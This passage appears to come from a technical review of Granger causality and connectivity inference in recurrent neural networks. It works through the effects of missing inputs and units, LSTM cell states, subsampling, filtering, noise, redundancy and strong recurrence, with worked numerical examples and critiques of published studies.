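Shao and colleagues analyse this problem with causal graphs that include the selection as an extra node. Selection that depends only on values already among the predictors does not change the relation between those predictors and the target's next value, but selection that depends on that next value or on later activity can. In one of their simulations, choosing and aligning events by the driven signal could reverse the inferred direction.

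They also tested this on recordings from a rat's hippocampus, where area CA3 projects to area CA1 with no known path back. The analysis recovered the known direction when they selected events by the activity of CA3, but not when they selected them by the activity of CA1. They therefore recommend selecting events by the activity of the presumed cause when testing each direction. However, their argument covers only one-way coupling, and most pairs of units in a recurrent network can influence each other.

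When trials from a fully recorded network are sorted by its choice, the timing of the window matters most. Sorting does no harm if the window comes after the choice, because the network's next values depend only on its present ones. Sorting by a choice that comes after the window can distort the estimated links. This is a risk for Asadpour and Wong-Lin, who separated correct from error trials and used sliding windows of 75 to 400 milliseconds. Grouping trials by input or by the network's state at the start of the window is a safer way to study the period before a decision.

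### Checking whether one model fits

An analyst can test for a change by splitting the data and fitting a VAR to each part. *sysbreak* (2026), which describes software for finding breaks in economic data, applies this approach to house prices and economic growth. House prices helped predict growth after a break in 1985 (p = 0.005) but not clearly before it (p = 0.088). These two p-values alone are weak evidence of a change, since the link would be significant in both periods at a 10% threshold. Testing whether the coefficients differ between the periods is better.

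To test whether two groups of rows have different coefficients, the analyst fits one VAR to all the rows and a separate VAR to each group, for each target unit. The test statistic is the number of rows times the log of the ratio of the pooled fit's error variance to that of the separate fits. It has one chi-square degree of freedom for each extra coefficient. For unit B in the example with A and C, 1,000 rows give a statistic of about 184, well above the 5% threshold of 7.8.

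The two groups can be the first and second halves of a window, to detect drift, or trials from different stable states. For X and Y, the halves would show no difference because both contain the same mixture of trials. Splitting those trials by stable state, with a separate mean for each group, gives a statistic of about 288 for 1,000 rows, well above the same threshold of 7.8.

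## What the recording leaves out: shared inputs, missing units and skipped time steps

The hidden choice that X and Y shared in the last section could also count as a driver missing from the table. The recovery guarantee assumes that no drivers are missing, whether they are inputs, units or values from skipped time steps.

Suppose an input u takes a new random value of variance 1 at every step. It reaches unit X after one step and unit Y after two, and each unit adds its own noise of variance 0.25:

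X(t) = u(t−1) + e₁(t)

Y(t) = u(t−2) + e₂(t)

X and Y are not connected. If the table holds only their traces, Y's own past does not help predict Y, and the error variance is 1.25. But X's latest value is a noisy copy of u(t−2), the input Y is about to receive. Using it lowers the error variance to 0.45, so the Granger value from X to Y is ln(1.25/0.45) = 1.02, twice the value of either real connection in the three-unit chain. The value from Y to X is zero, so the false connection appears to run only from X to Y.

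If the analyst adds the past of u to both models, the error variance for Y is 0.25 with or without X, and the false link disappears.

### When a missing input does no harm

The link from X to Y comes from the difference in delay. If the same input reaches both units at the same step, neither unit's past helps predict the other's next value, and both Granger values are zero. The input then leaves only a correlation of 0.8 between the two residuals at the same step. The guarantee still holds because it allows units to share part of their noise. Arai (2019), in *A new Granger causality measure for eliminating the confounding influence*, also distinguishes shared input that reaches all units at once, which produces no false directed link, from delayed input, which can produce one.

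This holds only for white input, whose values are independent from step to step. If u instead keeps 0.9 of its value at each step, still with variance 1, and reaches both units after one step, each unit's past contains a noisy reading of an input that has barely changed. The Granger value is then 0.13 in both directions with one lag, and still 0.08 with unlimited lags.

In a plain recurrent network, the input term B u(t) reaches every unit at the same step. Delays can differ only if the experimenter feeds in delayed copies or the input also travels through an unrecorded unit. An analyst who records every unit can therefore leave out a white input without creating false links, at least in a linear network. The pulses of a flip-flop task are close to white if they arrive at random steps, but a stimulus that lasts a hundred steps is not, nor is a context signal that stays on for a whole trial.

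*VARX Granger analysis* treats links of similar strength in both directions as a possible sign of a missing common cause. This sign would reveal the slowly changing input but not the delayed one, which produces a link in only one direction. Correlated residuals are no better as a warning. The correlation is 0.8 for the harmless input, 0.53 for the slowly changing one and zero for the delayed one, which does the most damage.

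An analyst who records an artificial network can fully meet the premise. It fails only if they leave out the input, keep only some of the units, average units into groups, or record an LSTM's outputs without its cell states.

### Missing units, averaged units and hidden cell states

An unrecorded unit that feeds both X and Y and keeps 0.9 of its value at each time step would produce the same false links as the slowly changing input, with a value of 0.13 at one lag. A missing unit can also be a relay between recorded units, as when leaving unit 2 out of the chain brings back the pairwise link of 0.22 from unit 1 to unit 3.

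Timing can show that a signal passed through a missing unit. In a plain recurrent network, a direct connection acts after exactly one step, while a signal through one missing unit takes two. *Inferring the temporal structure of directed functional connectivity in neural systems* (Barnett and Seth, 2019) describes a single-lag test, which leaves out one past value of the source rather than all of them. When unit 2 is missing from the chain's recording, the coefficient from unit 1 to unit 3 is zero at the first lag and 0.64 at the second. An analyst who accepts only first-lag links would reject the link from unit 1 to unit 3.

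The first-lag coefficients of a linear network are exact if the missing units have no weights among themselves, including self-connections. If a missing unit keeps part of its value from one time step to the next, false coefficients appear at the first lag too. Trained networks usually have such weights, so the test helps filter out false connections but doesn't guarantee that the remaining ones are real.

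Lepperød, Stöber and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring causal connectivity from pairwise recordings and optogenetics*, conclude that naive regression in a partly observed system will not reveal causes. They simulated three neurons in which a shared stimulus excited A and B, but only B drove C. A widely used correlation method found that A influenced C too. Analysts also often select only some of the available signals before they start, and *The impact of latent confounders in directed network analysis* points out that this selection turns the excluded signals into hidden common causes.

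Adding more units to an incomplete recording can make the map worse. Suppose A and an unrecorded unit H both feed C, and H also feeds B. A has no effect on B and shares no common cause with it, so the Granger value from A to B is zero when C is left out of the analysis. C's activity depends on both H and A. When C is included, A's past helps to separate H's contribution to C from A's, which improves the prediction of B. If H keeps 0.9 of its value at each time step, A and H have variance 1, all weights are 1, and B and C have noise of variance 0.25, a two-lag analysis gives a false value of 0.06 from A to B.

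#### Averages of several units

Averaging units into groups, which neuroscientists call spatial aggregation, can make a link appear in the results where the network has no path. Suppose the only connections are from unit c to unit a and from unit b to unit d, both with weight 0.8, and each unit has noise of variance 1. If the table holds c, d and the average of a and b, the analyst needs b to predict d but has only the average. The past of c helps to remove a's share from the average, which gives a better estimate of b. The Granger value from c to d is therefore 0.06, and the coefficient is negative, so c seems to inhibit d.

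An average can also hide real connections. If a excites d and b inhibits it equally strongly, and a and b are independent with equal variance, their average has no correlation with d's next value, so neither connection appears in the map.

#### The memory inside an LSTM unit

A table of all the units' values and the inputs completely describes a GRU's state, so it needs no separate columns for the gates. An LSTM also has cell states, so a table of only its outputs and inputs is incomplete.

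For example, suppose an early input writes the same value s, which varies across trials with variance 1, into the cells of units J and M. M's output gate is open, so its output is s plus noise of variance 0.25 at every step. J's output gate stays closed until late in the trial, when J's output becomes s plus noise of the same variance. (This ignores the tanh and any effect of the noise on the cells.) J's earlier outputs contain no information about s, but M's latest output does. The Granger value from M to J at the step where J's gate opens is therefore 1.02, as in the opening example, even though neither unit affects the other.

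Adding lags makes this false link stronger at first because it gives the model more readings of s from M. With ten lags the value is 1.52. The link disappears only if the analyst adds J's cell state as a column, or if the table includes the input that set s and the lags reach back to it. The safest table for an LSTM therefore has two columns per unit, one for its output and one for its cell state. To test a unit as a source, the analyst should delete both of its columns, because a cell state left in the reduced model can substitute for the missing output.

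### Skipped time steps

Values from skipped time steps are missing variables too. If the recording keeps only every second step, the network's rule has to run twice between one row and the next. For a linear network this gives

x(t+2) = W² x(t) + W e(t+1) + e(t+2)

The noise terms are independent of everything in earlier rows, so this is an ordinary one-lag VAR with W² in place of W. The analysis then recovers W² correctly, but an entry of W² adds up all two-step paths from one unit to another. In the chain, the only two-step path runs from unit 1 to unit 3, with a strength of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Recording every third step gives W³, which is zero because the chain has no three-step path:

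| Direction | Every step | Every second step | Every third step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1→2 | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |
| 2→3 | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |
| 1→3 | 0 | 0.22 | 0 |

When only every second time step is recorded, Granger causality misses both real connections and finds only a false one. No threshold or longer recording can help, because these are the exact values for unlimited data.

Adding lags doesn't help either, because earlier rows contain no information about the skipped noise. Taking the square root of W² doesn't identify W, because W and −W have the same square. They also produce the same noise covariance, so even with a perfect half-rate recording, we can't distinguish a linear network with Gaussian noise from one with the sign of every weight reversed.

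The chain is an extreme case because its units keep none of their previous value at each step. Krause and colleagues' slower units keep nine tenths of theirs. If saturation is ignored and the weights along a path are 1, recording every second step gives a direct connection a coefficient of 0.18 and a two-step path only 0.01, so skipping one step does little harm. Recording every tenth step gives coefficients of 0.39 and 0.19, which makes the two-step path about half as strong as the direct connection.

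In a fully recorded linear network of this kind, skipping time steps cannot make a connection appear to run backwards. Every entry in a power of W follows existing connections in their own direction, so if no path leads from unit A to unit B, no link from A to B appears. *On the Sensitivity of Granger Causality to Errors-in-Variables, Linear Transformations and Subsampling* (Anderson, Deistler and Dufour, 2019) gives an example in which dropping every second step adds a false reverse link to a one-way influence. But one of the signals in that example needs infinitely many lags even before any steps are dropped, which in a network would usually mean that something else was missing as well.

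Brain signals run in continuous time, so every recording misses what happens between samples. In *Detectability of Granger causality for subsampled continuous-time neurophysiological processes*, Barnett and Seth (2016) solved a two-signal model with a fixed delay and found that the Granger value falls exponentially once the sampling interval exceeds the delay. They also found intervals at which a real influence is almost undetectable and others at which coarser sampling makes it easier to detect. They note that Granger warned in 1969 that a long sampling interval can make a simple one-way mechanism look like mutual influence within the same time step.

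Newer methods try to infer the process at its original time step. *Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series Data by Constraint Optimization* (2016) criticizes Granger analysis for modelling only the transitions between recorded steps, and looks for features of the faster process that fit the data. *Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series with Proxy Variables* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) treats each skipped value as a hidden variable and uses the same signal's next recorded value as a stand-in for it. This method does not assume linearity, but it needs the later value to carry some information about the skipped one, and in the chain it carries none. Someone who runs the network can avoid the problem by saving every step.

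### Smoothing and measurement noise

Smoothing mixes each value with earlier ones. In theory, this leaves Granger values unchanged if the filter treats each trace separately and its effect can be undone exactly without using future values. Barnett and Seth (2011), in *Behaviour of Granger causality under filtering*, make the broader claim that Granger values stay the same under any invertible filter, meaning one whose effect can be undone exactly. Anderson and colleagues call this too broad, because a filter that adds some of one signal's past to another creates a link between them even if the two were independent.

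Delays violate that last condition. If B drives A after two steps and the processing delays B's trace by three, A's changes come before B's in the table and A appears to drive B. Smoothing some units more heavily than others, or with a window centred on a later step, can cause the same error.

Even a harmless filter causes trouble when the model has too few lags. Suppose the analyst replaces every trace in the chain with its average over the current and previous steps. With one lag, a false link of 0.04 appears from unit 2 back to unit 1. Unit 1's smoothed value contains two successive noise terms that the model cannot tell apart, and unit 2, which received the older one, helps to separate them. With ten lags, the false value is below 0.003. Barnett and Seth found the same problem in practice, with filtering increasing the number of lags required and often changing the inferred links. (Asadpour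 and Wong-Lin smoothed the activity of their decision network too, which matters for interpreting their result.)

Measurement noise removes information, so its effects are harder to undo. If the recording of unit 2 in the chain has measurement noise of variance 1, conditioning on it no longer blocks the path from unit 1 to unit 3. Unit 1's past helps to correct the noisy reading of unit 2, which leaves a false link of 0.06. Anderson and colleagues describe measurement noise as a missing variable, because recording the noise would solve the problem.

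For two signals, Anderson and colleagues prove that measurement noise in the source alone cannot create a false link from source to target, but noise in the target usually does if the target influences the source. Suppose B keeps 0.9 of its value from one step to the next, has variance 1, and feeds A one step later with weight 1. A's own noise and the measurement noise on B both have variance 0.25. A's past then adds information about B's true past, so a one-lag analysis gives a Granger causality of 0.08 from A to B when it should be zero. Anderson and colleagues also prove that weak noise does little harm, because the false reduction in error variance shrinks with the square of the noise variance.

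A saved trace has no measurement noise apart from rounding. The common 16-bit format rounds values between 1 and 2 to steps of about 0.001. This rounding is negligible compared with internal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, but it could matter in a network with almost no internal noise.

State-space models avoid the false links that come from using too few lags, and according to Barnett and colleagues this advantage extends to recordings with missing units. But they cannot recover information missing from the recording. In the example with measurement noise on B, the false value falls from 0.08 with one lag to 0.014 with unlimited lags. A state-space analysis would correctly give 0.014, since A's past does improve the prediction of B's noisy trace. For the chain recorded at every second step, it would give the same wrong map as the VAR. To do better, the analyst would have to model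 the true values as hidden states and test the connections between them, which requires further assumptions about the noise.

### Including the input as a known regressor

The direct remedy for a missing input is to add it to the model. In a VARX model (X for exogenous, or external, input), each unit's equation contains the past of all units and the values of the input, but the input has no equation of its own. *VARX Granger analysis* tests inputs the same way as units. In 1,000 simulations of 1,000 steps each, with either 6 or 60 signals, the test reported an influence where none existed about 5% of the time, as it should, and detected every real influence.

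In the same paper's example from human physiology, volunteers breathed in a set rhythm, and their pupil size and heart rate seemed to influence each other. The links in both directions vanished once respiration was in the model. That model treated respiration as an ordinary signal with its own equation, but treating a common driver as an external input also removes its effect. The external treatment needs fewer coefficients and assumes that the network does not affect the signal. This assumption holds for a fixed stimulus but not for a task where the network's output changes what it receives next, as when a network steers a simulated animal through a maze.

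The model must include enough lags of the input. In the opening example, one lag of u explains X but not Y, which receives the input a step later, so the false link from X to Y keeps its full value of 1.02. Adding a second lag removes the link. In a plain recurrent network with every unit recorded, one lag is enough.

Gated networks are harder because a linear term cannot fully describe the effect of an input that acts through a gate. The part the model misses is still shared by many units, so it can produce false links between them.

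Including the input in the analysis also removes the variation it caused. In a network with no internal noise, the known inputs determine every unit's activity once the effect of the starting state has faded, so little variation may be left to show which unit drives which.

### Partial Granger causality

A researcher without a record of the input might try to estimate its effect from the other units. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2008) proposed partial Granger causality for this in *Uncovering Interactions in the Frequency Domain*. They fit the same full and reduced models as in the conditional analysis, but before comparing the target's residuals, they remove the part that can be predicted from the other units' residuals at the same step. If one disturbance hits all units at once, most of it can be estimated from the other units' residuals. Barrett and colleagues show that this is equivalent to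 adding the other units' present values to both models, while the source still contributes only its past.

Guo and colleagues tested partial Granger causality on five simulated signals with known connections and 2,000 time points. All five signals received a common input, with a random strength for each, and a hidden variable with the same strength and delays in every signal. The hidden variable's contribution had 29 times the variance of each signal's own noise. Conditional Granger values were all very small, and the conditional analysis missed the connection from signal 4 to signal 5. Partial Granger causality recovered the correct structure. On the macaque recordings that Ding and colleagues had used, it also found a link from area 7a to 7b that the conditional analysis did not find, but there is no wiring diagram to check the direction of influence.

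This was a favourable test, since the hidden variable affected every signal equally. Barrett and colleagues say that the method can compensate only for hidden influences that affect the source, the target and the remaining signals to roughly the same degree. Small changes to the opening example show how much depends on this. Add a third unit, Z, which receives the missing input and has noise of variance 0.25 like the others. In each of the following cases, the correct value from X to Y is zero:

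| Missing input | Conditional value X→Y | Partial value X→Y |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches X first, then Y and Z together | 1.02 | 0.22 |
| Reaches X, Y and Z one after another | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Reaches only Y and Z, together; X drives Z | 0 | 0.58 |

In the first case, Z's present value reveals part of what Y has just received. With ten units like Z, the false value would fall to 0.008. In the second case, Z receives the input too late to help.

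The third case is the most worrying for a recurrent network. White input reaches Y and Z at the same step, which does no harm to the ordinary analysis. Partial Granger causality uses Z's present value to estimate that input, but Z also contains a signal from X (with weight 1 and variance 1). X's past helps to subtract this signal, which improves the estimate of the input and therefore the prediction of Y, so the correction creates a false link from X to Y. This situation should be common in a trained network, where most units feed many others and inputs arrive everywhere at once.

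The first published dispute was about the negative values that Guo and colleagues' measure sometimes produced. They had argued that the measure could be negative. In *Does partial Granger causality really eliminate the influence of exogenous inputs* (2012), Roelstraete and Rosseel called the negative values a serious flaw and refuted the argument, as Barrett and colleagues had also done. They then repeated the comparison with the same five-signal model. Partial Granger causality still removed hidden influences better than conditional Granger causality, at least when they judged significance by block bootstrapping, which resamples whole stretches of the recording instead of relying on a formula. Because the model was the same, their result supports the original simulation but does not extend it to hidden inputs that affect only some signals.

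Arai objects that partial Granger causality removes the disturbance the target shares with the other signals, whereas a false link from source to target comes from the disturbance those two share. For two signals with influence in only one direction, Arai therefore predicts the source from its own past, treats the residual as the new noise at each step, and adds the previous step's residual to both models. The test then counts a link only if the source's full value predicts the target better than its new noise does.

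This requires a source with some memory. In the opening example, X keeps nothing from one step to the next, so its value at each step is just that step's noise. The test finds no link from X to Y, which is correct here, but it would also find none if the connection existed. Arai also leaves out hidden variables that are autocorrelated, as most missing units in a recurrent network would be. Neither correction is a good substitute for recording the input.

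### Recording overlapping subsets in turn

If an experimenter can record only some of the units at a time, several sessions with different subsets can still provide a complete picture of the network, but the result depends on what the analyst combines.

Combining finished maps from separate sessions does not work well. In the earlier example, an unrecorded unit, now called Z, keeps 0.9 of its value at each time step and feeds X and Y. If three sessions record the pairs X and Y, X and Z, and Y and Z, the first yields the false links between X and Y. The other two cannot be used to rule those links out because neither records both X and Y.

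Combining covariances does work, because least squares needs only the covariance of each pair of columns, at the same step and at the chosen lags, and each session supplies these for its own pair. With all of them in one matrix, a single regression gives the same coefficients as a complete recording would. For Y, these are 1 for Z and 0 for X, so the false link is gone. The same approach works for a plain network with a known activation function if the analyst uses the tanh of each trace as a predictor. Simeon also estimates weights from partial recordings, and the results depend heavily on how varied the activity is, as the next section discusses.

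To assemble the full covariance matrix from partial recordings, every pair of units must be recorded together in at least one session. If an experimenter can record 50 of 100 units at a time, they can divide the units into four groups of 25 and record two groups per session, which takes six sessions. With 20 units at a time, ten groups of 10 require 45 sessions. The network must also behave the same way in every session, with the same inputs and the same mixture of stable states. If the recordings are short, the assembled matrix may not be a valid covariance matrix, because its entries come from different data, and the regression can then give absurd results.

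This is easier in a simulated network, because the experimenter can repeat a run by restarting the network with the same initial state, inputs and random seed. The repeat is identical apart from small rounding differences on some hardware, so columns from different runs can be placed side by side in one complete table. Assembling covariances is more useful as practice for brain recordings, because brain activity cannot be replayed.

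Some units may go unrecorded in every session. Random stimulation can still isolate the effect of a recorded unit, because the stimulation is unrelated to anything hidden. Economists call such a signal an instrumental variable. The estimate is the change in the target's average activity divided by the change that the stimulation caused in the source. Lepperød and colleagues could not use light pulses this way, because the pulses in their setting excite many neurons at once. They instead used the few milliseconds after a spike when a neuron cannot respond, which occur at nearly random times relative to the pulses.

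In an artificial network, the experimenter can add an independent random perturbation to each recorded unit and measure all the recorded units one step later. An effect that passes through an unrecorded unit takes at least two steps, so any response after one step comes from a direct connection. In the opening example, perturbing X leaves Y unchanged.

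## Independent variation: noise, redundancy and strong recurrence

The recovery guarantee requires fresh, independent noise in each unit, in addition to a recording of every unit, input and time step. Most artificial networks have no such noise. Without it, even a complete recording can produce a useless map, because a unit's trace may contain nothing that the other traces don't already contain, and the analysis then can't tell which unit drives a target.

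In the two-unit network that stores a choice, both units start at zero and receive opposite inputs, so the second trace is always the first with its sign reversed. Unit 1's rule, tanh x₁ − tanh x₂ + u, then gives the same result as 2 tanh x₁ + u. Two unconnected units that each excite themselves with weight 2 would therefore produce the same traces from the same inputs, so no analysis of these traces can distinguish the two networks.

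### Zero divided by zero

Even when the traces differ, the Granger ratio can break down. Take a linear network without noise or input:

x₁(t+1) = 0.8 x₁(t) − 0.6 x₂(t)

x₂(t+1) = 0.6 x₁(t) + 0.8 x₂(t)

The two values trace out a circle. If its radius is 1, each unit has variance 0.5. With one lag, the full model predicts unit 1 perfectly, while the model without unit 2 has an error variance of 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.18. The Granger value is ln(0.18/0), which is infinite. With two lags, unit 1's own past predicts it perfectly, because x₁(t+1) = 1.6 x₁(t) − x₁(t−1). Both error variances are then zero, so the Granger value is undefined, even though the connection is the same.

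In any noiseless linear network of N units without input, a unit's last N values predict its next value exactly, by the Cayley–Hamilton theorem. The two prediction errors that Granger causality compares are then both zero, so software either stops with an error or returns a ratio of rounding errors.

In a noiseless tanh network, a linear model usually leaves some error, so the ratio is defined. But all of that error comes from the curvature of tanh, which a linear model can't fit. The chi-square threshold assumes random residuals, so it isn't justified here.

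The weights can sometimes be recovered without noise. According to *Network reconstruction may not mean dynamics prediction* (2024), random recurrent networks can be reconstructed well from chaotic activity, even though small errors grow until future activity becomes unpredictable. Chaotic activity presumably varies in enough directions for a regression to separate the units' effects. A Granger ratio based on the correct model would still have a denominator of zero, so the analyst would have to use the regression coefficients instead.

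### Activity in a few dimensions

Trained networks often settle into much simpler activity. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) trained networks with wiring from the fly's compass circuit to hold a heading. In 31 of 36 networks, the compass neurons' activity formed a ring in its top two principal components, the two directions in which it varied most. *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks* (2017) produced a similar ring in a network of 4,000 units by building structure from only two patterns into W.

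If the activity of n units stays within k dimensions, a linear analysis can recover only how W acts on those dimensions. Adding to W any matrix that maps every visited state to zero doesn't change the traces, so n(n − k) of the n² degrees of freedom in W are undetermined. For 100 units with two-dimensional activity, that is 9,800 of 10,000.

Ulusarslan, Kilbertus and Schneider (2026), in *Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments*, prove this for noiseless linear systems with known inputs. The activity stays within what they call the visible subspace, which contains the starting state, the input directions, and everything the dynamics produce from them. All matrices that fit a sufficiently varied recording agree inside this subspace and can differ arbitrarily outside it. A fitting method returns one of these matrices, often without indicating that others fit equally well.

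In tests on sparse systems with ten variables, three of four fitting methods recovered the dynamics inside the visible subspace almost exactly when there was no measurement noise, but their estimates of the whole matrix were still wrong. Identifiability depended strongly on the starting state. Among sparse systems that inputs alone could not fully explore, all were identifiable when every variable started away from zero, but only 27% were when about a quarter of the variables did.

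*Fundamental limitations of network reconstruction* (2015) proves that, in general, finding which weights are zero requires data just as informative as finding their values. An analyst can narrow the set of possible networks by adding an assumption, as *JEDI* (2026) does by favouring low-rank weight matrices, but the accuracy of the result then depends on how well the assumption holds.

The limit is less strict for tanh networks if the analyst uses tanh of each trace as a predictor. Applying tanh bends a plane of activity into extra dimensions, which can in principle reveal more of W. However, activity may vary so little in those dimensions that the weights remain very hard to estimate.

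Noise in the input doesn't solve the problem. Ger and Barak studied linear networks in which each weight wᵢⱼ is proportional to uᵢvⱼ, where u and v are two lists with one number per unit. Activity that starts at zero stays in the plane spanned by u and the input weights. Adding to v any list perpendicular to this plane changes the weights but not the activity. They built two networks with the same hidden dynamics but different connectivity, and found that input noise did not distinguish them, because it enters through the input weights and so keeps the activity in the plane. The two networks behaved differently only after further training.

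### Two units with the same signal

Redundancy is a milder form of the same problem. Suppose units A and B both carry a signal that takes a fresh value of variance 1 at every step, and each adds some noise of its own. Both feed unit C with weight 0.5, and C has noise of variance 1. The Granger value of each connection shrinks as A and B become more alike:

| Own noise variance in A and B | A→C (and B→C) | A and B tested together |
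|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 0.047 | 0.72 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.70 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 |

When A and B are identical, removing either one from the model doesn't worsen the prediction of C, because the other supplies the same information. The map then shows no link from either to C, although together they account for half of C's variance. If A and B each have independent noise with a variance of 0.01, the Granger causality for each connection is only just above the 5% significance threshold of 0.0038 for 1,000 time steps, so the analysis would often miss one or both connections.

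Angelini, de Tommaso and colleagues (2009), in *Redundant variables and Granger causality*, call a group of sources redundant if deleting them all together increases the prediction error by more than the sum of the increases from deleting each one alone. In their example of two sources with equal weights, this happens whenever the sources are positively correlated. They suggest testing redundant signals as a group. Testing A and B this way would correctly show that at least one of them drives C, but not whether A, B or both do.

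In *Synergy and redundancy in the Granger causal analysis of dynamical networks*, Stramaglia, Cortes and Marinazzo (2014) produced redundancy through recurrence alone. They simulated four noisy units that all influenced one another and jointly drove a fifth. When strong coupling made the four nearly synchronous, conditional analysis missed the connection from one of them to the fifth, while pairwise analysis found it. Around the onset of synchrony, every method they tried missed it.

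Stramaglia and colleagues propose adding back the pairwise links that the conditional map cannot explain as indirect. This may help describe information flow, but it is risky for recovering wiring. In another of their examples, an unrecorded source drives several signals and, later, a target. They count the pairwise links from these signals to the target as correct because the signals carry information about it, even though none of the signals has a connection to the target.

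A small Granger value can still be detectable. *Neural Networks with Non-Uniform Embedding and Explicit Validation Phase* (2015) simulated up to 20 redundant sources with 2,500 time points. A fully conditioned nonlinear analysis gave very low values, but they were always significant.

Short recordings make full conditioning worse, whether or not the signals are redundant. Marinazzo, Pellicoro and Stramaglia (2012), in *Causal Information Approach to Partial Conditioning in Multivariate Data Sets*, simulated 16 units connected in a tree for only 100 steps. Pairwise analysis found every real connection and rejected 92% of the absent ones, whereas full conditioning missed many real ones. Conditioning on only the few units most informative about the source gave a better balance between finding real connections and rejecting absent ones. This method would not help with A and B, because the unit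 most informative about A is B.

### Strong recurrence and false connections

Redundancy mostly hides connections as long as the fitted model has the right form. If the form is wrong, strong correlations can also create false ones. Suppose A drives C with weight 1 and B does not, but the model uses a slightly wrong version of A, with an independent error equal to 1% of A's variance. With unlimited data, the regression gives these coefficients:

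| Correlation between A and B | Coefficient for A (true value 1) | Coefficient for B (true value 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.007 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.045 |
| 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.999 | 0.17 | 0.83 |

The error in the model is the same in every row. When A and B are moderately correlated, B is a poor substitute for the missing part of A. When they are almost identical, B predicts A's true value better than the model's version of A does, so the regression attributes most of the effect to B.

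*Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks* (Das and Fiete, 2020) reports this kind of error in simulated neural circuits. Medical Xpress' *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits* describes the set-up. Das and Fiete arranged neurons in a ring and gave each one the same "Mexican hat" pattern of weights to the others, which rises and dips with distance along the ring. A single number, r, scaled all the recurrent weights without changing the pattern. At low r, the network resembled a sensory circuit, which mainly responds to its input. At high r, it resembled a memory circuit and formed patterns of activity on its own, so neurons with no connection between them became strongly correlated.

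A wide range of inference methods then inferred connections between such neurons, even with unlimited data from every cell, so the errors can't be due to short recordings or unrecorded neurons. Das and Fiete attribute them to a mismatch between the network's true dynamics and the model used for inference. They consider this mismatch inevitable with real circuits.

*Self-Supervised Discovery of Neural Circuits in Spatially Patterned Neural Responses* (Yoon, 2025) measured the error in connection weights inferred from a similar ring of 100 neurons, recorded for 4.8 million steps. One method was a generalized linear model (GLM), which predicts each neuron's spikes from a weighted sum of recent activity passed through a fixed function. It inferred connections between neurons that were weakly connected or unconnected, and its normalized error in the weights was 0.244. The error fell to 0.125 when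 Yoon changed the ring's weights so that it formed only one bump of activity, which reduced the misleading correlations.

Yoon's own method, a graph neural network that learns the weights and the prediction rule together, had errors of 0.061 and 0.048 in the same two tests. Part of this advantage may come from the method's assumptions that the weights are symmetric and that there are no self-connections. Yoon does not claim that the inferred circuit is the only one that fits the activity.

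A slowly rotating external input made the spikes of the many-bump ring easier to predict, but the GLM's error in the weights rose slightly, from 0.244 to 0.259. Yoon suggests that the recurrent weights explained less of the spike timing because the input determined so much of it.

An earlier simulation had also linked strong coupling to poor estimates. *A Bayesian approach for inferring neuronal connectivity from calcium fluorescent imaging data* (2011) added a few "command" neurons that strongly drove the rest of a network. The network's activity became less diverse, and the estimates were wrong even for weak connections.

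Das and Fiete's remedy is to push the circuit far from its usual activity with a simple suppressive input and use the data recorded shortly afterwards. They say only that this might reduce the bias. Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* points out that the experimenter does not need to target and track many neurons individually. An earlier version of Das and Fiete's paper, *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly coupled recurrent circuits*, also suggested injecting strong noise.

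With an artificial network, the analyst can instead correct the model. In a plain tanh network with independent noise, regressing on the tanh of each trace removes the mismatch. Strong correlations should then no longer create false links, though they would still make real connections harder to detect.

### Recovery with and without stimulation

Simeon tested how much independent variation matters by stimulating simulated circuits. The circuits had 8, 12 or 30 units with random, non-negative weights. Chaotic pattern generators inside the circuits drove their activity, and the experimenter could add fresh Gaussian noise to individual units at every step. In the baseline tests, each session recorded about two thirds of the units, and Simeon combined the covariances across sessions before estimating W.

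The error below is the typical (root-mean-square) error per weight, before and after a step that Simeon calls Granger refinement:

| Units | Steps | Estimate | After refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100 | 0.157 | 0.150 |
| 8 | 1,000 | 0.131 | 0.127 |
| 12 | 100 | 0.234 | 0.154 |
| 12 | 1,000 | 0.112 | 0.095 |
| 30 | 100 | 0.185 | 0.106 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 0.060 | 0.053 |

Simeon compares these errors with a chance level of about 0.54 to 0.56, a weak comparison that makes recovery look very good. Simeon kept the networks stable, which forces the weights to be small in larger networks. For example, if each unit in a 30-unit network receives six connections of weight 1/6, the network is right at Simeon's stability limit, and guessing zero for every weight would give an error of only 0.075. Simeon also reports a correlation of 0.90 between the true and estimated weights in the baseline configuration,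 which is much better evidence of recovery.

With 12 units, 900 steps and at least two thirds of the units recorded, moderate stimulation reduced the error from above 4.0, which is far worse than chance, to about 0.03. Without stimulation, the pattern generators left almost no variance in some directions of activity. Estimating W means dividing by these tiny variances, which turns small errors into huge weights. Recovery was somewhat worse with very strong stimulation than with moderate stimulation.

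Recording fewer units per session also increased the error. At one-third coverage, the error was 0.592 before refinement and 0.307 after it, compared with 0.094 after refinement at full coverage.

Simeon also compared activation functions. A linear estimate is exactly right for a linear network, yet the error there was about 0.19, twice the 0.094 for tanh. The explanation lies in the condition number of the covariance matrix, which is the variance in the activity's strongest direction divided by the variance in its weakest. It was about 19 with tanh, which kept the activity within bounds, and about 700 in the linear network, whose activity drifted widely. ReLU, which passes positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, also had an error of about 0.19. (The sigmoid, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, had an error of 0.14. Simeon calls it the worst of the four, which these numbers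 contradict.)

The pattern generators responded to the network's state, so their drive was correlated with the activity that Simeon used as a predictor. This correlation contributed 3.5 times as much error as treating tanh as linear.

The refinement step sets a weight to zero if the two units' covariance at the same time step is larger than their covariance one time step apart. It also removes self-connections and, where appropriate, negative weights. Despite its name, it is not a Granger test, because it doesn't compare prediction errors with and without a source. In Simeon's tests, it typically kept every real connection and reduced the error by about 6% beyond the effect of removing self-connections.

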